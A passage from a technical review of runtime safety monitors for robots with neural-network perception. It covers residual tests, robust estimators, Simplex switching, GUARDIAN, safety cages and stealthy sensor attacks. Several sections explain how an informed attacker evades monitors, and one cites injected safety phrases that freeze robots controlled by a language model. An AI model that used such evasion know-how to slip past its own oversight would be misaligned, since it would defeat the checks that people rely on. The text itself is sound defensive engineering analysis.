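$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma$$

The first term penalises large errors reported with a small $\sigma$, and the second discourages the network from reporting a large $\sigma$ everywhere. The article prints the penalty with twice this logarithm, which would train the network to report standard deviations 29 per cent too small. This may be a misprint, but Valentin and colleagues do find the predicted standard deviations slightly overconfident and suggest increasing them by about 20 per cent.

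The monitor calculates the pose that best fits the four corners predicted by the network, projects the real corners into the image from that pose, and compares the two sets. It divides each difference by the predicted standard deviation, squares the result, and adds up the squares, so a difference of 3 pixels contributes 9 to the sum if $\sigma$ is 1 pixel but only 1 if $\sigma$ is 3. Four corners give eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent therefore requires a threshold of 9.21. If the true standard deviations were 20 per cent larger than predicted, the same threshold would produce false alarms on about 4 per cent of images.

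The published algorithm would reject good images and accept bad ones if an engineer copied it literally. It rejects an image when the chi-square probability density is above a limit, but with two degrees of freedom the density is highest when the corners fit perfectly. The accompanying text describes the usual rule, which rejects an image when the sum exceeds the threshold.

On the 1,261 validation images, the sums closely followed the expected chi-square distribution. Valentin and colleagues then recreated a common failure in which the network puts the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft pose fits both the true near corners and the false far corners, and the sums were clearly separated from the normal ones. They report neither a detection rate nor results for smaller displacements, and they do not test an attack.

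The observability conditions explain why the monitor rejects the whole set of corners instead of trying to repair it. Any three corners determine the pose, apart from a few alternative solutions, so the system can usually detect a single false corner. It cannot reliably identify which corner is false, because any two corners give only four coordinates for six unknowns. A fifth known point in a suitable place, such as a runway marking, could allow the system to identify the false corner.

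At least for small errors, six of the eight dimensions in which the corners can be wrong correspond to a change of pose. An attacker who moves all four corners to where they would appear from a different position therefore leaves no residual. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test weakens as the corner errors become more correlated and fails if they are perfectly correlated. Correlated errors are quite likely under attack because all four corners come from the same network and the same image. More corners would not help if the attacker moved them consistently too. But if inertial sensors supplied the three angles, only three unknowns would remain, and a false pose that requires the wrong angles would leave a residual.

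An attack could also change the predicted standard deviations. Doubling all of them would cut the sum to a quarter, so a sum of 30 would fall to 7.5, which is below the threshold. The check on the network's output should therefore not rely only on the network's own uncertainty estimates. A designer could set a maximum for each standard deviation and treat larger values as a failure.

### Estimating an unknown input

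A disagreement between the prediction and the measurement can also mean that the measurement is right and the robot moved unexpectedly. An unknown-input estimator allows for this by estimating the cause of the movement along with the state. Azizi, Anurag and Wan (2025), in *Towards Resilient Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles*, use a model that, in the notation of the Kalman filter, is

$$s_{k+1} = F s_k + G d_k + B u_k + w_k, \qquad z_k = H s_k + v_k$$

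where $u_k$ is a known command, $d_k$ is the unknown input, and $w_k$ and $v_k$ are noise. The matrix $B$ turns the command into a change of state, and $G$ determines which parts of the state the unknown input can change. The estimator requires every component of this input to have a distinct effect on the next measurement, so it needs at least as many measured quantities as unknown inputs.

If an estimator allows as many unknown inputs as it has independent measurements, it offers no protection against a false measurement. Suppose it predicts a car at 1020 pixels, measures it at 1026, and allows one unknown push along the road. A push of the right size explains the whole difference, so the estimate moves to 1026, whereas the ordinary filter in the aerial tracker would move it only to 1024. With two independent position sources, readings of 1026 from both suggest a real manoeuvre, but readings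 of 1026 and 1020 cannot both result from the same push.

Azizi and colleagues combine this method with distributionally robust estimation, which does not assume that the noise has exactly the stated mean and covariance. It considers a set of possible distributions, called an ambiguity set, and minimises the error under the worst of them. For measurement noise with a stated covariance $R$, the set contains Gaussian distributions with mean $c$ and covariance $\Sigma$ that satisfy

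$$c^{T}R^{-1}c \le \theta_3, \qquad \theta_1 R \preceq \Sigma + cc^{T} \preceq \theta_2 R$$

The designer chooses the limits $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$. In the aerial tracker, the stated noise has a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Along one axis, $\theta_3 = 1$ would allow a bias of up to 5 pixels, and $\theta_2 = 4$ would allow a total root-mean-square error of up to 10 pixels. A switch to a car 30 pixels away would far exceed both limits. They would have to be at least 36 to include it, and an estimator designed for errors this large would also give little weight to correct measurements.

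The estimator also passes the normalised innovation through a function $\psi$ before the correction. Such estimators typically use this kind of function to limit the influence of outliers. If $\psi$ capped the innovation at two standard deviations, a detection 30 pixels from a settled prediction would move the aerial track by 12 pixels, compared with 20 for an ordinary correction. A gate would discard the same detection. The cap keeps some information from a measurement that is surprising but genuine, though it also lets a false measurement influence the track in every frame where it appears.

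Azizi and colleagues compared their estimator, which combines unknown inputs with ambiguity sets, with three others in the CARLA driving simulator: a Kalman filter, an unknown-input estimator without ambiguity sets, and a distributionally robust estimator without unknown inputs. They report that the combined estimator was more accurate and robust. They suggest choosing the limits from empirical data, which is reasonable for weather and sensor wear, but an attacker could cause errors beyond those in the data.

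### Drones that combine odometry with unreliable detections

Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, tested redundancy of a more limited kind on real robots. Two small quadrotors had to fly 0.9 metres apart, using a ground vehicle as a common landmark. Visual-inertial odometry, which estimates motion from a camera and inertial sensors, was meant to supply each drone's velocity and orientation. A detection network supplied the position relative to the vehicle. The distance $z_c$ follows from the width of the bounding box,

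$$z_c = f\,\frac{W}{w}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $W$ the vehicle's real width and $w$ the width of the box. A box that is 15 per cent too wide makes the vehicle appear 13 per cent closer.

A Kalman filter combines the two sources. If the network misses the vehicle, the filter skips the position update but still uses the velocity. Otherwise, it discards any detection beyond a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.4 and uses the nearest of the rest. Only one drone was under attack, and the researchers produced the effects by hand, either changing the vehicle's label so that the filter had no detection to use, or adding false boxes with a higher confidence than the true one. The table shows selected runs, with the deviation presumably in metres.

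| Effect on the attacked drone | Deviation from the intended spacing | Sum of the filter's reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 41 |
| 40% of detections missing | 0.09 | 75 |
| 80% missing | 0.10 | 232 |
| 95% missing | 0.62 | 1,985 |
| Ten false boxes, shifted by up to 15% | 0.12 | 40 |
| Ten false boxes, shifted by up to 45% | 0.25 | 46 |
| Ten false boxes, shifted by up to 75% | 0.21 | 46 |
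| 20% missing and five false boxes, shifted by up to 75% | 0.12 | 103 |

The drones tolerated missing detections well until only one in twenty remained, because the filter could use the measured velocity between detections. One long gap, rather than the average detection rate, may have caused the worst run's result. With the published noise settings, the filter's peak uncertainty in that run corresponds to roughly 240 steps, or 8 seconds, without an accepted detection.

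In every run with ten false boxes, the deviations were larger than with 80 per cent of detections missing, yet the filter's reported uncertainty hardly changed. The filter's equations imply that a covariance monitor responds to missing measurements but not to false ones, and these results from real flights support that. In the run with shifts of up to 30 per cent, the filter selected a wrong box after about 11 seconds, and the formation drifted. The filter also assigns less noise to detections with higher confidence, with a variance of 0.09 at a confidence of 0.8 and 0.05 at 0.9, so a confident false box has more influence once it has passed the gate.

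Under the observability condition, the two sources complement each other but do not provide redundant positions. Without the detections, the filter cannot determine the drone's position from velocity, so it cannot detect a constant position error present from the start. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani measure the loss of observability with a ratio that equals 1 when no detections are missing. This ratio can be misleading because, at their typical interval of 35 milliseconds, it would still be 0.49 over ten steps without any detections, although the position is unobservable.

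The experiments consist of 16 runs, one for each condition, and do not test a filter without these protections for comparison. They therefore show that the design can keep working under these effects, but not how much it improves on an ordinary filter. The reported deviation also uses the estimated spacing, which may differ from the true spacing. The researchers simulated the odometry from an external motion-capture system. A real visual-inertial system would use a camera, and if the detector shared that camera, an attack on the images could also corrupt the velocity.

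### When supposedly independent sources fail together

Redundancy is most useful if the sources rarely fail at the same time. If each of two sources fails in 1 per cent of cases and the failures are independent, both fail together in 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of each source's failures has a cause that affects both. With a failure rate of $p$ for each source, the probability that both fail is

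$$P_{\text{both}} = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

For $\beta = 0.1$, the probability that both sources fail together is 0.00108, or about once in 1,000 cases. Shared causes account for 93 per cent of these joint failures. With a third source, all three would fail together in one in a million cases if their failures were independent, but still in about one in 1,000 if the same causes affected all three.

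The difference is even larger for a monitor that compares the sources. It raises an alarm if two wrong estimates differ, so it misses only joint failures that produce similar positions. Independent errors seldom agree, but a common cause can shift both estimates in the same direction.

Many robots have such causes built in. If two networks process the same camera image, an altered image reaches both. An adversarial image designed to fool one network may also fool another, especially if both learned from similar data. Three networks on one camera should therefore count as one sensor against an attacker who can alter the image, and a majority vote among them does not satisfy the $2q$ condition. Estimates from different sensors can still share a map. For example, Shen and colleagues' check against lane markings uses a different sensor from LiDAR localisation, but an error in a common map could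 affect both.

Position estimates are less likely to fail together when their sensors rely on different physical principles. A printed pattern can mislead a camera without changing the shape that LiDAR measures, but an object with an unusual shape can affect both. A safety cage can compare satellite positioning with visual positioning, which share no sensor, though an attacker with enough equipment could interfere with both at once.

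PercepGuard's detection rate fell when a simulated attacker controlled other sensors as well as the camera. But those tests assumed the attacker could falsify each sensor, so they do not show how often a single physical object could fool a camera and LiDAR together.

Showing that two sources rarely fail together takes many tests. If they never do so in $N$ independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the joint failure rate is about $3/N$. Supporting a claim of less than one joint failure in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no joint failure. The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and an attacker can look for a rare input that fools both sources and use it every time.

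## What the system does after an alarm

An alarm protects a robot only if the system responds to it, and Huang and colleagues did not specify a response for the aerial tracker. Possible responses range from ignoring one measurement to abandoning the mission.

| Response | What it needs | How long it stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the measurement | A prediction good enough to judge the measurement by | Until the next good measurement, ideally one frame later |
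| Reduce its weight | A score that falls as the source gets worse | While errors are brief, since a lasting bias still gets through |
| Coast | A motion model and a correct estimate at the start | Until the uncertainty exceeds what the task tolerates |
| Switch to another estimator | A second estimate that the same attack has not reached | Until the second estimate drifts or fails too |
| Restrict the robot's actions | Limits on where the robot could be and a model of how it moves | As long as those limits are correct |
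| Stop or hand over | A safe resting state, or a person ready to take control | Indefinitely at rest in a safe place; otherwise until traffic, fuel or the person's attention becomes the problem |

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a ground vehicle or a hovering aircraft can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle and a spacecraft has to enter a safe orbit.

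The system usually reduces a measurement's weight by raising the noise variance that the filter assumes for it. In a settled aerial track, quadrupling that variance halves the position gain from 0.67 to 0.33, so a detection 15 pixels ahead of the prediction moves the estimate by 5 pixels instead of 10. If the detections stay displaced, the estimate still moves the full distance, but more slowly.

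### How long a filter can coast

The growth of uncertainty sets a time limit on coasting. In the aerial tracker, the variance of the predicted position after $n$ skipped updates is

$$p_n = 49.8 + 51.8\,n + 21.8\,n^2 + 3\,n^3$$

in square pixels. The cubic term comes from changes in velocity that the filter cannot see. After five skipped updates, or 4 seconds, the gate is wide enough to contain another car 60 pixels away. A designer could therefore set the limit from the distance to the nearest neighbour, and end the track or ask an operator for help when the gate reaches it. Joint filters extend this limit by tracking the neighbours too.

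A robot that estimates its own position can often coast for longer, depending on which sensors it can still use. If it relies on an accelerometer with a constant error of 0.1 m/s², the position error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.1\,t^2$ and reaches half a metre after 3.2 seconds. If it relies on a velocity measurement that is off by 0.05 m/s, the error takes 10 seconds to reach half a metre.

Both calculations assume that the estimate was right when coasting began, which is not true if the alarm came late. One accepted detection 15 pixels ahead of the car leaves the aerial track 10 pixels too far ahead and 5 pixels per frame too fast. If the filter then coasts, the position error grows to 25 pixels in three frames. Restoring an estimate stored before the attack would avoid this error, but only if the monitor can identify when the attack started.

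### The Simplex architecture

To stop or restrict a robot safely, the system must act while the robot can still recover. The Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998, is the standard design for this. It pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler, verified backup, and a decision module chooses between them.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, and as recoverable if the backup, starting from that state, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. If a car is heading towards a wall at 100 km/h and is half a metre away, its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable.

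In each control cycle, the decision module predicts the state that the capable controller's command would produce. If that state is recoverable, the module passes the command on. Otherwise it applies the backup's command, which still works because the current state is recoverable. The system therefore never leaves the recoverable set, whatever the capable controller commands.

This guarantee holds only if the system starts in a recoverable state and the prediction is accurate. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the backup and the decision module must run correctly in every cycle, so a crash of their operating system removes the protection. The recoverable set also has to be known. Engineers can calculate it in advance, which is hard for complicated robots, or simulate the backup's manoeuvre during operation. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a longer simulation is more sensitive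 to noise and errors in the model. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers describe this set still constrains the switching logic.

For a robot with learned perception, the condition most likely to fail is that the decision module has the true state. Suppose a robot can brake at 2 m/s² and estimates that a wall is 10 metres away. It can stop from any speed up to $\sqrt{2 \cdot 2 \cdot 10} = 6.3$ m/s, so the module allows nearly that speed. If an attack has shifted the position estimate and the wall is really 7 metres away, the backup controller will brake as planned, but the robot will still hit the wall at about 3.5 m/s because the module switched controllers too late.

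The decision module also needs a rule for when to switch back from the backup. It can return control as soon as the danger has passed, which may cause rapid switching back and forth, or keep the backup running until a separate condition is met. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a dwell time, a minimum period under the backup that lets the system stabilise first.

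### Simplex for obstacle detection

Engineers can protect the decision module from a fooled network by giving it a perception method that they can analyse. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this for a self-driving car. Its safety layer runs a geometric algorithm on LiDAR data and checks whether the neural network has detected every obstacle the algorithm finds. If the network has missed one and a collision is possible within the car's stopping time, the car brakes.

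The analysis shows how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. This leads to a speed limit. If the car can decelerate at $a$, the computer takes at most $L$ seconds to react, and the available stopping distance is $D$, the highest safe speed solves

$$D = vL + \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad v = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

For the back of a saloon car in the simulator, with $a = 7.5$ m/s² and $L = 0.01$ s, the limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. The stopping distance at that speed is about 21 metres, although the simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 metres.

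On real driving data, the algorithm detected 7,402 of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. Bansal and colleagues inspected the other 163 by hand and found no real misses. They attributed 153 to labels larger than the object and 10 to an object that the algorithm had split in two. The guarantee covers stationary obstacles above the minimum height. The researchers injected missed detections instead of attacking the network, and an attack on the LiDAR could still affect the safety layer. After the response, the car cannot resume its journey until someone fixes the fault.

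### A safety cage for satellite and visual positioning

A car brakes for an obstacle, but if one of its position sources may be wrong, it can often keep driving using another. *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT* (Gomez, Griggio and colleagues) describes a 2026 design from Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, and the technology company GMV. It discards, down-weights and switches between two positioning engines.

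The satellite engine supplies an absolute position about once a second. The visual engine processes pairs of images from two cameras five times a second. One neural network finds distinctive points in the images and another matches them between images. The engine then uses geometry to compute the car's change in position and orientation. An extended Kalman filter combines the outputs of the two engines. The system has no inertial sensor, so the filter infers velocity and acceleration from the positions and its motion model.

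The safety cage sets a weight between 0 and 1 for each engine in two stages. It first applies cut-offs written in temporal logic. For example, the satellite engine must satisfy

$$\Box_{[0,3]}\; \text{HPL} < h$$

where HPL is the horizontal protection level, the radius within which the receiver claims the true position lies except with a probability of $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and $h$ depends on the width of the road. A violation sets the satellite engine's weight to 0 and raises an alarm. Similar rules exclude the visual engine if an image freezes for 2 seconds or a camera is unresponsive for 10. In low light, the cage instead switches to a different feature-finding network. If both weights are 0, the cage sends a critical alarm to the vehicle controller.

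The printed formula for frozen images forbids any freeze during the window, but its description in the text allows freezes of less than 2 seconds. An engineer who copied the formula would get more alarms than seems intended.

If an engine passes the cut-offs, a sigmoid function turns a health score $x$ into a weight:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x-c)}}$$

The weight is 0.5 at $x = c$, and $k$ determines how steeply it changes. For the satellite engine, $x$ is the negative of the ratio of the current protection level to its average over the last 20 steps, and $c = -1.5$. The weight therefore drops to 0.5 when the protection level reaches 1.5 times its recent average. For the visual engine, the cage calculates three such weights from the number of image features, the time needed to find them and the reported covariance, and uses the smallest.

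The cage compares a value with its own recent average, so it reacts to a sudden change but stops reacting if the change lasts. If the protection level triples and stays there, the weight first falls almost to 0. It is back at 0.5 after ten steps and close to 1 after 20, although the receiver's uncertainty is still three times what it was. Only the fixed cut-off can then exclude the engine.

Gomez and colleagues tested the cage in the CARLA driving simulator on 360 scenarios with different maps, weather and satellite coverage. Each scenario had one fault, which either limited the number of visible satellites or blacked out or froze one or both camera images. They compared the cage with each engine alone and with a filter that used fixed weights. Global error is the distance between the estimated and true paths, and local error is the error in the movement from one step to the next. The root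 mean square (RMS) within a run gives extra weight to large errors. All values are in metres.

| Error | Safety cage | Satellite only | Visual only | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global RMS, median scenario | 4.86 | 20.14 | 16.24 | 6.10 |
| Global RMS, mean of all scenarios | 8.51 | 62.73 | 68.32 | 23.39 |
| Global RMS, worst scenario | 83.77 | 3,139.90 | 1,094.30 | 660.28 |
| Global median, worst scenario | 74.95 | 291.17 | 912.08 | 22.91 |
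| Local RMS, median scenario | 0.89 | 5.40 | 0.42 | 1.36 |
| Local RMS, worst scenario | 30.18 | 492.14 | 16.89 | 205.63 |

In the median scenario, the cage was only slightly better than fixed weights. It helped mainly in the bad cases, where it reduced the mean global error by almost two thirds. However, the visual engine alone had smaller local errors, and fixed weights had a smaller worst median error. Half of the scenarios had a global RMS error of more than 4.86 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane, so the fused position was often not accurate enough to keep a car in its lane.

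The thresholds and time windows were tuned on some of the test scenarios, so the results probably overstate how well the cage would do on new ones. The tests also used injected faults rather than optimised attacks. A black image sharply reduces the number of features, and a lost satellite raises the protection level, but a careful attacker could avoid both effects, for example by sending false satellite signals that agree with each other. None of the listed checks compares the two engines' positions, although a disagreement between them would be the most direct sign of such an attack.

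### GUARDIAN

The safety cage tries to produce one good position. GUARDIAN, from February 2026, instead accepts that the position may be wrong and restricts the robot's commands. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, assume that an attacker can change each input value by at most $\epsilon$. Software for neural network verification then calculates the lowest and highest estimates, $\underline{x}_t$ and $\overline{x}_t$, that the network could have produced from the original input. Adding the network's ordinary error $e$ gives a set that contains the true state:

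$$\bar{\mathcal{X}}_t = [\,\underline{x}_t - e,\ \overline{x}_t + e\,]$$

The filter also needs a function $V(x)$, which the designer calculates in advance by a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It is at least zero when some sequence of commands can keep the robot safe from state $x$, even under the worst disturbances. For a proposed command $u$, the filter calculates the worst outcome over all possible states $s$ and disturbances $d$:

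$$\Phi(\bar{\mathcal{X}}_t, u) = \min_{s \in \bar{\mathcal{X}}_t,\; d} V(f(s,u,d))$$

where $f$ gives the next state. If the result is at least zero, the command goes through. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the command that has the best worst outcome. No alarm is necessary, since the filter assumes in every step that an attack may be under way.

The proof that this keeps the robot safe requires that one direction of control help in every risky state in the set. For example, an aircraft that may be near the left edge of a runway should turn right. If it may be near either edge, no single turn helps in both cases, and the guarantee no longer applies. This condition depends on the current image, so the system can check it only during operation.

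Rober and colleagues first simulated an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s on a runway 20 metres wide, using a network to estimate its position from 8-by-16-pixel images. An attack with $\epsilon = 0.021$ drove the unprotected aircraft off the runway, while GUARDIAN kept it on. For a short stretch the set of possible positions extended beyond the edge, but the filter steered the aircraft as sharply right as possible, and all 100,000 sampled paths consistent with the images stayed on the runway. Each step took 0.032 seconds, within the 0.1 seconds available.

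In another simulation, a robot followed a roughly circular path using its distances from four landmarks. A standard filter that treated the estimate as correct let the robot leave its permitted area, but GUARDIAN kept it inside in every sampled run. GUARDIAN also kept the robot further from the boundary in places where the landmarks' arrangement made the estimate more vulnerable.

In a third example, this caution reduces the robot's usable range. A single position has to stay between −1 and 1, and the sensor is much easier to mislead near the lower end. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the published sensor model implies that GUARDIAN has to stop the robot at an estimated position of about −0.6, because the true position could already be −1. If nobody is attacking, the robot loses a fifth of its range for no benefit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, it has to stop at about −0.24 and loses almost two fifths. At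 the upper end, it can still go to 0.95.

Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with three filters based on control barrier functions, which are conditions on the command that keep a system from crossing a boundary. Two of the filters were more cautious than GUARDIAN, and the third let the robot cross the lower limit. The comparison is useful for judging caution, but the researchers note that the three filters were not designed for adversarial attacks.

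The method's main limitation is that $\epsilon$ has to be known. A small change to every pixel fits this assumption, but a printed patch can change a few pixels by much more. The time needed to calculate $V$ also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the proof covers only one control input at a time. The experiments used very small images or a handful of distances, and none used a physical robot.

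### Whether the system can decide when to switch

GUARDIAN needs a limit on how much each measurement can change. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) asks whether a decision module can still evaluate its switching condition when an attacker can set a few measurements to any value. The application is radio networks, where a learned controller balances the load between cells, partly using reports from mobile phones. The argument concerns a general linear system, so it also applies to robots that fit that model.

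Suppose the attacker controls up to $q$ measurements, there is no noise, and the module switches only after the system has left a specified trigger region. The module can guarantee safety if the quantities that matter for safety remain observable after any $2q$ measurements are removed. This condition is also necessary when the untrusted controller can steer the system into an unsafe state that the attack hides. The result extends the observability condition for redundant sensors.

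This is less demanding than recovering the whole state. A delivery robot on a pavement, for example, may need to know its distance from the kerb but not how far along the street it is. A model of six cells arranged in a ring tolerated one corrupted measurement if safety depended on every cell, two if it depended on a single cell, and three if it depended only on the total load.

If the condition fails, an attacker can make a safe history and an unsafe one produce identical measurements, so better detection cannot tell them apart. In a simulation where the safe limit was 1, a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation never switched, and the state reached 52.9. Another monitor switched at step 5, as soon as the explanations disagreed. The best one checked every state consistent with the measurements and switched when any of them passed the trigger, which happened at step 13.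 The state never exceeded 0.58.

Al-Eryani proves that this last monitor remains safe as long as its set of possible states includes the true one. If there is noise, this requires a correct bound on it. Availability is still unresolved, because the set may be so large that the monitor keeps the system on its backup permanently. An attacker who can push the state as far as the trigger can also force the switch to the backup at any time.

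Trusted measurements help a great deal. In the six-cell model, three counters that phones could not influence were enough to determine the state, so all six phone-based measurements could be false without affecting the decision. The protected sensor in Yan and colleagues' drone monitor has a similar role. If a robot's decision module reads only the output of one camera network, the condition fails as soon as an attacker controls that output.

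These results are for a linearised model, mostly with six cells, and an attacker who knows the model exactly. When the attacker's model was off by 1 per cent, the false measurements became detectable in 92 per cent of trials. The proof assumes that the set of corrupted measurements is fixed, as does the earlier theory of redundant sensors.

### When the alarm is what the attacker wants

If a safeguard stops the robot, an attacker can stop the robot by triggering the safeguard. *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles* (2019) describes how jamming a vehicle's sensors can induce an emergency stop, and examines whether an attacker could do this to a whole fleet. It also describes a more dangerous attack, which feeds the car false information before jamming its sensors. The car then carries out its stop using an estimate that is already wrong, the same problem that makes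 coasting fail after a late alarm.

*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) uses the term "semantic denial of service" for attacks that push a self-driving car into an overly cautious decision, such as stopping permanently or giving up a necessary turn. The car may brake hard on a motorway exit or block a lane, forcing other drivers into the oncoming one. Cars can also be overly cautious without an attacker. In one case the paper describes, a car called for remote help twice, which made things worse, and the trip was delayed by more than ten minutes until a road crew arrived.

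Delays like this add up even when false alarms are rare. If a robot raises one false alarm per hour of driving and each takes ten minutes to resolve, it spends a seventh of its time stopped. A dwell time can also reduce the number of images an attacker needs to alter. If the robot stays on its backup for 5 seconds after each alarm, an attacker can keep it there by triggering one alarm every 5 seconds. At 30 images a second, that may require altering only one image in 150.

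Handing over to a person becomes less reliable after repeated false calls, because operators learn to ignore the alerts, including genuine ones. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) finds that injected safety phrases can make robots controlled by a language model freeze or call an operator unnecessarily. None of the tested rules in the model's instructions reliably separated false warnings from real ones. The paper suggests checks outside the language model, such as verifying a speaker's voice or using a hardware interlock.

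Experience with fighter aircraft also shows how much false alarms matter. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, rolls it level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The designers wanted the system to act only after an alert pilot would have, and used tests with pilots to set this point at 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

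A robot can reduce the harm by reserving its strongest response for errors that would matter. Perception Simplex does this by braking only when a missed obstacle is within reach of the car. To trigger braking, an attacker then has to fake a danger, not just make the sensors disagree. But a false obstacle directly ahead would still stop the car, because the car can't safely drive through it unless the system is sure it is false.

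## Attackers who know the safeguard

An adaptive attacker knows which safeguard a robot uses and chooses the attack accordingly. Such an attacker would avoid the attacks that a monitor detected in earlier tests, so a high detection rate in those tests is weak evidence of protection.

A monitor has to tolerate sensor noise and normal manoeuvres, or it would raise alarms constantly. It therefore accepts a whole set $\mathcal{A}$ of measurement sequences, and an informed attacker can aim to stay inside that set. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of sequences that the attacker is able to produce, and $J(y)$ the harm that results from sequence $y$, such as how far a car leaves its lane. The worst harm without an alarm is

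$$J^{*} = \max_{y \,\in\, \mathcal{A}\cap\mathcal{R}} J(y)$$

Without a monitor, the worst harm is the same maximum taken over all of $\mathcal{R}$. The monitor reduces the worst harm this attacker can do by the difference between the two maxima, ignoring any harm done before an alarm.

The argument assumes that the attacker knows $\mathcal{A}$ well enough to aim for it and can produce a harmful sequence inside it. It also assumes that no trusted sensor contradicts the false measurements.

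### Measuring harm instead of detection

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a way of comparing monitors. The paper assumes an attacker who controls a sensor or an actuator and knows the physical model, the statistical test and the alarm threshold. If an engineer lowers the threshold, the attacker weakens the attack to match, so the detection rate is by definition zero at every threshold and cannot be used to rank monitors. The paper instead compares the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time with the expected time between false alarms.

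In the first tests on a room-sized water treatment plant, a monitor with a linear model and a cumulative-sum test detected every attack. An attacker who knew how the monitor worked could still push the water's pH below 5, where the acid damages the plant's membranes, without triggering this kind of monitor. This took less than three minutes when the monitor used a linear model and more than five when it used the most detailed nonlinear one. The better model did not prevent the damage, but it gave the operators more time to notice it in some other way.

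In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow. When the monitor tested each measurement separately, undetected attacks succeeded unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. A cumulative test prevented the overflow, with one false alarm every 170 minutes. That rate is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

The advantage of the cumulative test follows from how much error each test permits. Let $|r_i|$ be the size of the prediction error at step $i$, in standard deviations. Over $n$ steps without an alarm, a single-step test with threshold $h$ and a cumulative test with threshold $\tau$ and subtracted constant $b$ guarantee

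$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_i| \le nh \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_i| \le \tau + nb$$

For Gaussian errors, the single-step test with $h = 3.29$ gives one false alarm per 1,000 measurements, and the cumulative test with $b = 1$ and $\tau = 5$ gives roughly the same rate. Over 100 steps, the single-step test allows a total error of 329 standard deviations, while the cumulative test allows only 105.

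This advantage may not apply to a robot that tracks a car. The tank's flow rates are known, so a false drift in the reported level keeps producing prediction errors, whereas the aerial tracker's filter adjusts to a steady drift.

### Attacks that every detector confuses with noise

A better test can reduce the harm from an undetected attack, but in some systems no test can limit it. In *False data injection attacks in control systems*, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) studied a linear system with Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter, an optimal controller and a failure detector. They derived a necessary and sufficient condition under which an attacker who falsifies some of the sensors can destabilise the system without triggering the detector. According to the paper's web page, one theorem is correct but its published proof is wrong, and the page links to a sketch of a new proof.

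Later work calls a system "perfectly attackable" if an undetected attack can make the error grow without limit. For Kalman filters, this requires an unstable system and compromised sensors that observe the unstable motion in a suitable way, according to the summary in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020). A system is unstable if small deviations grow when nobody controls it, as when an upright pendulum starts to fall. If an uncompromised sensor measured the growing motion, its readings would eventually conflict with the false ones.

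A robot that is not perfectly attackable can still be unsafe, because a bounded error can be large enough to send a car off the road.

Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, extended the analysis to nonlinear systems without assuming a particular detector. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, then added cameras and neural networks. Let $p_{FA}$ be a detector's false-alarm rate and $p_D$ the probability that it detects the attack. They call an attack $\epsilon$-stealthy if no detector, at any time, achieves

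$$p_D > p_{FA} + \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would detect the attack at most 6 per cent of the time, whatever statistics or learned model it used. A sufficient condition is

$$D_{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P) \le \ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

where $P$ is the probability distribution of all the measurements without an attack and $Q$ their distribution under attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ expresses how much the two differ, and is zero if they are identical. For $\epsilon = 0.05$, it may be at most 0.0025.

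The same reasoning shows how much an existing test could be improved. On a settled aerial track, the innovation test detects a displacement of 10 pixels about 5 per cent of the time. The best possible test of that one measurement, with the same false-alarm rate and with the size and direction of the displacement known in advance, would detect it only 12 per cent of the time.

Khazraei and colleagues found that stealthy, harmful attacks are easier when the uncontrolled system diverges quickly and the controlled system settles quickly. Engineers want a controller that settles quickly, but such a controller also removes the small traces that the start of an attack leaves in the measurements. Similarly, a less accurate perception network can make it harder for an attacker to guarantee stealth, but it also makes the robot perform worse when it is not under attack.

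In one simulation, a learned controller used camera images and angular velocity to control an inverted pendulum. The attack drove the pendulum to an unsafe angle, and in some of the tested cases the innovations of an extended Kalman filter stayed at their normal level.

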